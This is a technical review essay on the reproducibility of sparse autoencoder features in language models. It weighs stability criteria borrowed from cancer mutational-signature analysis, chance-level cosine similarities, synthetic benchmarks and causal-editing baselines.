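An intervention on GPT-2 Large suggests that the model has both a general pattern for days of the week and specific patterns for individual days. Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven day components raised the score of every day's name by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and usually lowered the others. For example, Thursday's neurons raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered "Monday" by 0.9, although they also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6. A low-rank factorisation would find the general pattern and a high-rank one would find the specific patterns, and both results would be valid in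 this case.

Average scores changed little with the rank. Shafran and colleagues also found little change when they compared random starting values with two kinds computed from the data, and they conclude that the method is robust to the choice of starting values. But the averages could be similar even if different components came back, and SAE latents can score well without reappearing. Matching the components between starts, as signature researchers do, would directly test whether the same ones return, and would take little compute at rank 100.

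Plain NMF can still be used on image classifiers whose activations are never negative. *FACE* (2025) applied it to one such network and found that components became sparser as the rank rose in every image class tested. For golf images, starting values computed from the data gave a lower final error and more stable explanations than random ones, although runs can agree simply because they start from the same values.

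It is too early to say whether factorisation gives more reproducible features than SAEs. Standard NMF algorithms work on the whole table at once, whereas SAEs can train in small batches, which *Archetypal SAE* gives as a reason to prefer them for large data sets. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 components and say that using more would need more engineering. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, systematic comparisons between semi-NMF and SAEs at large scale are still limited.

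## Which of the cancer criteria carry over to neural network features

The argument for using the cancer researchers' checks on SAEs runs as follows:

1. NMF and SAEs both rebuild data by adding up parts in non-negative amounts.
2. Both usually have many solutions that fit about equally well, so one run does not show which parts the data determine.
3. The cancer checks detect this problem whatever the parts represent.
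4. The same checks should therefore work for SAEs.

The first two premises are broadly true, but the third is weak because the checks use numbers and procedures suited to mutation tables. SAEs differ from signature analyses in shape, sign, sample size and what researchers know about causes.

A signature analysis rarely has more than a few dozen components. Requiring every component to pass a stability test is reasonable for 12 signatures but not for 16,384 latents.

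Unlike mutational signatures, latents can point in opposite directions. Song et al. and Jedryszek and Crook both use the absolute value of the cosine, so two exactly opposite latents count as a perfect match. That suits methods like independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary, but SAE codes are non-negative, so a latent cannot replace its opposite.

Noise is a major concern when signatures are extracted from only a few hundred tumours. Most SAE latents are learned from much larger samples, so noise is a minor concern for them, and it matters more to check the effects of the starting values and the choice of text.

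Cancer researchers also know some causes of mutations, such as tobacco smoke and ultraviolet light, from evidence independent of NMF. Nobody has similar independent knowledge of the concepts inside a language model. But a researcher can copy a network exactly, change one activation and rerun the same input, which is impossible with a tumour. Independent evidence about SAE features is therefore easier to collect than evidence about mutational signatures, but harder to interpret.

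### Repeating the fit

Repeated fitting carries over well, but the main SAE seed studies train on the same text in the same order each time, whereas SigProfilerExtractor also varies the data. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, a shared order probably makes latents easier to match and probably contributed to the high average best-match cosine of 0.79 on Pythia 70M. Published reappearance rates may therefore overstate how well fully independent runs would agree.

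Poisson resampling does not carry over, because activations are not counts. The natural substitute is to train each SAE on a new document sample of the same size. Sampling whole documents is better than sampling single tokens, because the tokens in a document are related.

Ghosh and colleagues came close to this when they compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, but this mixes the effects of different data and less data. With 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma 2 2B, although the average cosine between matched decoder vectors was only 0.45. This could mean most latents were already moving towards recognisable features. But if the SAEs started from the same weights, as the paper's examples suggest, that could explain much of the agreement.

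A better design would combine several seeds with several samples of text, as Degasperi and colleagues did with 50 starts on each of 20 mutation tables. Using four seeds on each of four samples would require training 16 SAEs, far fewer than the 96 that Gerasimov and colleagues trained. This design would show whether a latent depends on the seed, the text or both.

### What counts as a match

A similarity threshold means little without knowing the similarity expected by chance, which depends on the number of dimensions and the number of candidates. The table gives approximate medians for this chance similarity. The signature rows assume random entries spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the SAE rows assume random directions.

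| Comparison | Dimensions | Candidates | Best cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature with another | 96 | 1 | 0.75 |
| One signature with a catalogue | 96 | 79 | Just over 0.8 |
| One latent with a GPT-2 SAE | 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 |
| One latent with a Pythia 70M SAE | 512 | 8,192 | 0.17 |
| One latent with a small SAE | 128 | 512 | 0.26 |

The closest of the 268 million possible pairs between two random GPT-2 dictionaries would have a cosine of only about 0.21. *Neighbor Crowding* checked this on trained SAEs by rotating one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. No rotated dictionary had a match at a cosine of 0.7.

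The rotation control is somewhat lenient because it also removes resemblance that doesn't come from shared features. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, which can make two dictionaries similar even if they have no features in common. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would be a stricter comparison.

A cosine of 0.7 between latents is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it does not show that they represent the same thing. A latent that blends two perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would match both at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.9, a blend would match its stronger feature only if the weaker one contributed less than about half as much. The 0.90 threshold for signatures is much closer to the similarity expected by chance, but SAE researchers could raise theirs to 0.9 to require closer agreement. Fewer latents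 would then count as stable, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 SAEs remained more stable than TopK SAEs at every threshold they tried.

Latents that point in similar directions also tend to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the explanations of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines. But the top group contained five-sixths of all the pairs, so these results cannot show whether 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 is the best threshold.

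Average scores also have a chance level. In an artificial test with 16 features in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had an average cosine of 0.63 with the true features, against 0.97 for TopK. With so few dimensions, a dictionary of random directions would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAEs recovered almost nothing. Song and colleagues also report a score of 0.80 for agreement between TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, which is far above chance because the model has 768 dimensions.

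Other measurements also need recalibrating. *Neighbor Crowding* fitted its predictor of stability to Pythia 70M. Given one stable and one unstable latent from GPT-2, the predictor ranked the stable one higher only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Rescaling its inputs to GPT-2's own averages and spreads raised this to 77%.

### Applying the stability rule to GPT-2

For whole genomes, Islam and colleagues require an average stability of at least 0.80 and no signature below 0.20. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, the latents had an average reappearance rate of 0.75, and 9.8% of them, or about 1,600, had a rate of at most 0.05. If reappearance rate were used in place of stability, the dictionary would fail both requirements.

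However, the cancer rule uses silhouettes, which are on a different scale from reappearance rates. Suppose a latent reappears exactly in 75 of 100 runs, and in the other 25 the matching assigns it an unrelated latent perpendicular to everything else. Its reappearance rate is about 0.75. Each of the 75 copies has an average distance of about 0.25 from the rest of its cluster and 1 from the nearest other cluster, so its silhouette is about 0.75. The 25 unrelated latents are as far from their own cluster as from any other, so their silhouettes are 0. The average silhouette for the cluster is 0.56.

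In this simplified case, the silhouette is roughly the square of the reappearance rate. A silhouette of 0.80 corresponds to a rate of about 0.89, and a silhouette of 0.20 to a rate of about 0.45. If the same relationship held for every GPT-2 latent, the dictionary would fail the average test. Its average silhouette would lie between 0.56, if all the latents had the same rate, and 0.75, if each of them reappeared either always or never.

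The conversion fails when matches are inexact. If all versions of a latent have a cosine of 0.72 with one another, its reappearance rate is 1, but at a cosine of 0.68 the rate is 0. The silhouette would only fall from 0.72 to 0.68, provided that all other latents are perpendicular. A latent can also reappear in every run but have a low silhouette because it has a close neighbour. Applying the cancer thresholds therefore requires calculating silhouettes directly, and even then 0.80 has no special justification for SAEs.

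The requirement that no component falls below 0.20 is a bigger obstacle. If each component independently had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, a solution with ten signatures would pass 99% of the time, but a dictionary with 16,384 latents would pass less than once in ten million attempts. Even Gerasimov and colleagues' most stable L1 SAE, with 0.3% unstable latents, has about 50 that would fail. The rule would reject almost every SAE, so it would not help in choosing between them.

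Rejecting a whole solution makes more sense for signatures, because the immediate decision is which rank to use. A solution also divides one set of mutations among its signatures, so one bad signature can distort the exposures of the others. For SAEs, rejecting single features is usually better, since Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary of mostly stable latents worked almost as well as the original.

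Deleting the unstable latents could still leave gaps. If a latent for "lion" has absorbed part of a general latent for words starting with L, deleting the "lion" latent leaves neither active on that word. Researchers should therefore recalculate the codes after deletion, just as they should recalculate exposures after removing a signature from a catalogue. Gerasimov and colleagues' brief retraining serves this purpose. Where unstable latents occupy the same subspace in every run, researchers could report the subspace instead of discarding it.

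### Choosing a dictionary size

Neither step of SigProfilerExtractor's rule for choosing the rank works well for SAEs. The stability thresholds would exclude every dictionary size unless someone relaxed them. The second step compares the fit of the remaining sizes with a significance test. With millions of activations, this test would detect even trivial differences in error, and because the error usually keeps falling as the dictionary grows, it would nearly always select the largest size. A p-value doesn't determine how large an improvement is worth having, so researchers would have to decide that themselves.

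Song and colleagues propose using agreement between seeds to choose how many latents should be active. If too many are active, several combinations of latents can represent the same activation, and if too few are, the SAE represents concepts inconsistently. Agreement should therefore peak in between. But on GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell steadily as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 80, so choosing by stability would select the smallest number tested.

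Agreement between runs is also an ambiguous guide to dictionary size. In Song and colleagues' artificial data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with one another. Part of this gap arises because the first score uses only the 80 latents that best match the true features, while the second averages over all 160. Surplus latents can therefore lower agreement even if every run finds all the true features.

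SAEs that were too small also agreed poorly. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the average cosine was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. In Pancotti and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, NMF solutions with too few components were extremely stable. An SAE with too few latents probably represents only a subset of the features, which varies with the seed. Low agreement between SAEs can therefore mean that the dictionary is too large or too small.

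### Tests with known features

Artificial activations built from known features are the direct counterpart of simulated tumours. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built them from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, which are unknown for a real network.

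When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

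A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and stability might not show whether it has either. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52.2% of latents were stable for TopK and 52.3% for BatchTopK, although the two types differed greatly in Korznikov and colleagues' test. The two types may behave more alike on real activations, but the contrast is a reason not to treat stability as a measure of accuracy.

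*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides more realistic artificial data. According to Shi and colleagues, it has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a few common features, many rare ones, and some that are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Its SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so most features cannot have their own. The main score is the average cosine over one-to-one pairs of latents and features, so the 12,288 features left unpaired do not lower it. Like precision in the signature benchmarks, this score needs to be reported with a measure of how much was missed.

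Shi and colleagues also describe David Chanin's finding that an SAE's directions and its activity were closest to the truth at different levels of sparsity. The sparsity that best recovers a feature's direction may therefore not be the best for detecting when the feature is present. Signature researchers similarly test these two tasks separately, as extraction and refitting.

Researchers can use the same data to test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs with three deliberately damaged ones and an "oracle" built from the true features. Two of the damaged SAEs have random weights, and the third has its decoder directions shuffled. If a benchmark does not rank the oracle clearly above the damaged SAEs, a high score on it is not evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features.

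### Ablation, steering and editing

The usual substitutes for laboratory exposure are steering and its opposite, ablation, which removes a latent's contribution from the network's activations. Researchers who expose cells to a chemical start with a known cause and see which signature appears, whereas with steering or ablation they start with a latent and see what changes in the output. A change in the output can show that the latent's direction affects the network, but not that the network uses it as a separate unit, since many other directions would also have some effect.

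A causal test therefore needs controls, as the laboratory experiments had untreated cells. Korznikov and colleagues provided some by training SAEs with parts held at or near random values. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder vectors, and a third allowed each decoder direction to move only as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they report that the baselines roughly matched ordinary SAEs:

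| Test | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The editing test measures whether an intervention changes one attribute, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The baselines did as well as the trained SAEs, so a good score is not enough to show that training found the network's own features.

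The third baseline was not entirely random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. With the 73,728 latents used for Gemma, the closest starting direction to any given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and turning that direction by 37 degrees could raise the cosine to about 0.67. This is just below the usual threshold for a match, so the baseline could learn a good deal about real features. The results from the two baselines with fixed random vectors are harder to dismiss.

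Comparing seeds would expose the baseline with fixed decoder directions, because two such SAEs from different seeds would have no matches at 0.7. A stability test can therefore reveal a failure that causal editing misses. Korznikov and colleagues gave all their models the same starting values, so their results do not include this comparison.

Stability tests can't detect causal differences between matched features. The *Neighbor Crowding* study found that matched latents are active on the same tokens, but notes that this does not show they play the same role in the network. Testing that would require ablating each latent and comparing the effects on the output. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark that does this and also tests the effect of replacing one matched latent with the other.

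### Consistency as a requirement

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test of an SAE. If features change with the seed, other researchers cannot replicate findings about them, and they have to interpret the latents again for every new SAE. Consistency matters even more when the training data are private, because outsiders cannot check the features against the data. Song and colleagues also point out that researchers tend to assume the features involved are well defined when they steer a model, remove knowledge from it or trace its circuits.

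They don't accept that instability is inevitable, and part of their case is a theorem about sparse codes. A dictionary satisfies the "spark condition" if two different codes with at most k active latents never produce the same activation. If two dictionaries satisfy this condition and exactly reproduce a suitable set of samples with such codes, they must be identical apart from order and scale. This can hold even when there are more latents than dimensions.

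The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible, but not that SAE training finds it. For D latents, the guarantee uses

k × C(D, k)²

samples, where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from D. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800 samples. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs came close to the true features with only 50,000, so the number is larger than necessary in practice. But for GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and 64 active, it exceeds 10³⁶⁰. Real SAEs also never reconstruct activations exactly.

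The measured agreement of 0.80 is stronger support, but it is closer to a best case than a typical one because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE. Agreement was also lower for latents that were rarely active. The average cosine between matched latents was 0.51 for the 127 least active latents, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most active. The rare features could include the ones that someone looking for unusual behaviour is trying to find.

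### SAEs as a useful decomposition

Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from instability that an SAE is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, one of many possible ways to divide them into categories. On this view, an unmatched latent, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, is not necessarily a mistake.

Performance on practical tasks gives this view some support. On Gemma 2 2B, one of Ghosh and colleagues' L1 SAEs scored 0.657 on causal editing after training on 5 million tokens, compared with 0.641 for the same design after 500 million. In their other comparisons, SAEs trained on such different amounts of data shared only a minority of their features, so two dissimilar dictionaries can apparently be about equally useful. But Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs also did well at causal editing, so similar scores might only mean that the test does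 not distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones.

*PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) seems to offer better evidence, because it reports physical effects that remained stable while the latents did not. The paper studies physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations such as the heat equation. Its experiments used three networks for each of six equations and three SAEs for each network. Each SAE had 512 latents for 128-dimensional activations.

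The SAEs for the same network had little in common. Matched latents had an average cosine of 0.35, not far above the 0.26 between a random latent and its best match, and only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Still, some latents tracked physical quantities closely. For example, one latent's activity had a correlation of 0.83 with the height of a moving wave. Patil and colleagues calculated these quantities from separate solutions of the equations rather than from the network's output, whereas language model researchers usually lack such independent knowledge.

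Patil and colleagues then removed single SAE latents from the network's activations and recorded where the solution changed. For the heat equation, 80% of the change fell within an average of 16.5% of the domain for SAE latents, compared with 70% for principal components. Across the six equations, the effects of SAE latents were 1.2 to 4.2 times as concentrated as those of principal components. They conclude that this concentration is a property of the network rather than of a particular SAE.

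Patil and colleagues used only one of the three SAEs for each network in their causal tests, so the results show variation between networks but not between SAEs. They report a spread between networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in their main table, which also reflect differences between concepts, range from 0.11 to 0.33.

The concentration itself is also partly built in. The network's output is a linear function of the activations they changed, so removing latent k completely changes the output by

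Δu = zₖ (W_out dₖ)

where zₖ is the latent's activity, dₖ its direction and W_out the network's fixed output weights. The bracket is the same everywhere, so the output changes exactly where the latent is active. SAE latents are inactive over much of the domain by design, while principal components are almost never zero. Another sparse method had more concentrated effects than the SAE for three of the six equations.

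Comparing concept-related latents with other latents of similar activity would be fairer. The paper's methods define a positive difference to mean that the unrelated latents had more concentrated effects than the concept-related ones. The average difference was positive for four of the six equations. But elsewhere the paper treats a positive difference as a success.

*PhysSAE* therefore gives little support to the claim that causal results hold when the dictionary changes, but researchers could test this by repeating the interventions with all three SAEs and comparing the maps of where the output changes. The original study took 1.2 hours on one graphics card, so the test would take little compute. If dissimilar latents produced the same maps, Paulo and Belrose's view would have much better support.

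How much consistency matters depends on the claim. Someone who claims that a latent detects legal citations can test this on new text, whether or not another SAE would have found the same latent. Other researchers can use the same saved dictionary, much as cancer researchers refit tumours with the same COSMIC catalogue.

Song and colleagues' requirement is right for claims about which features a network has. One run is weak evidence that a latent reflects the network rather than the seed, and even weaker evidence that a feature is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that the model will never lie. But about 35% of the latents in one of their SAEs had no match in any of eight others.
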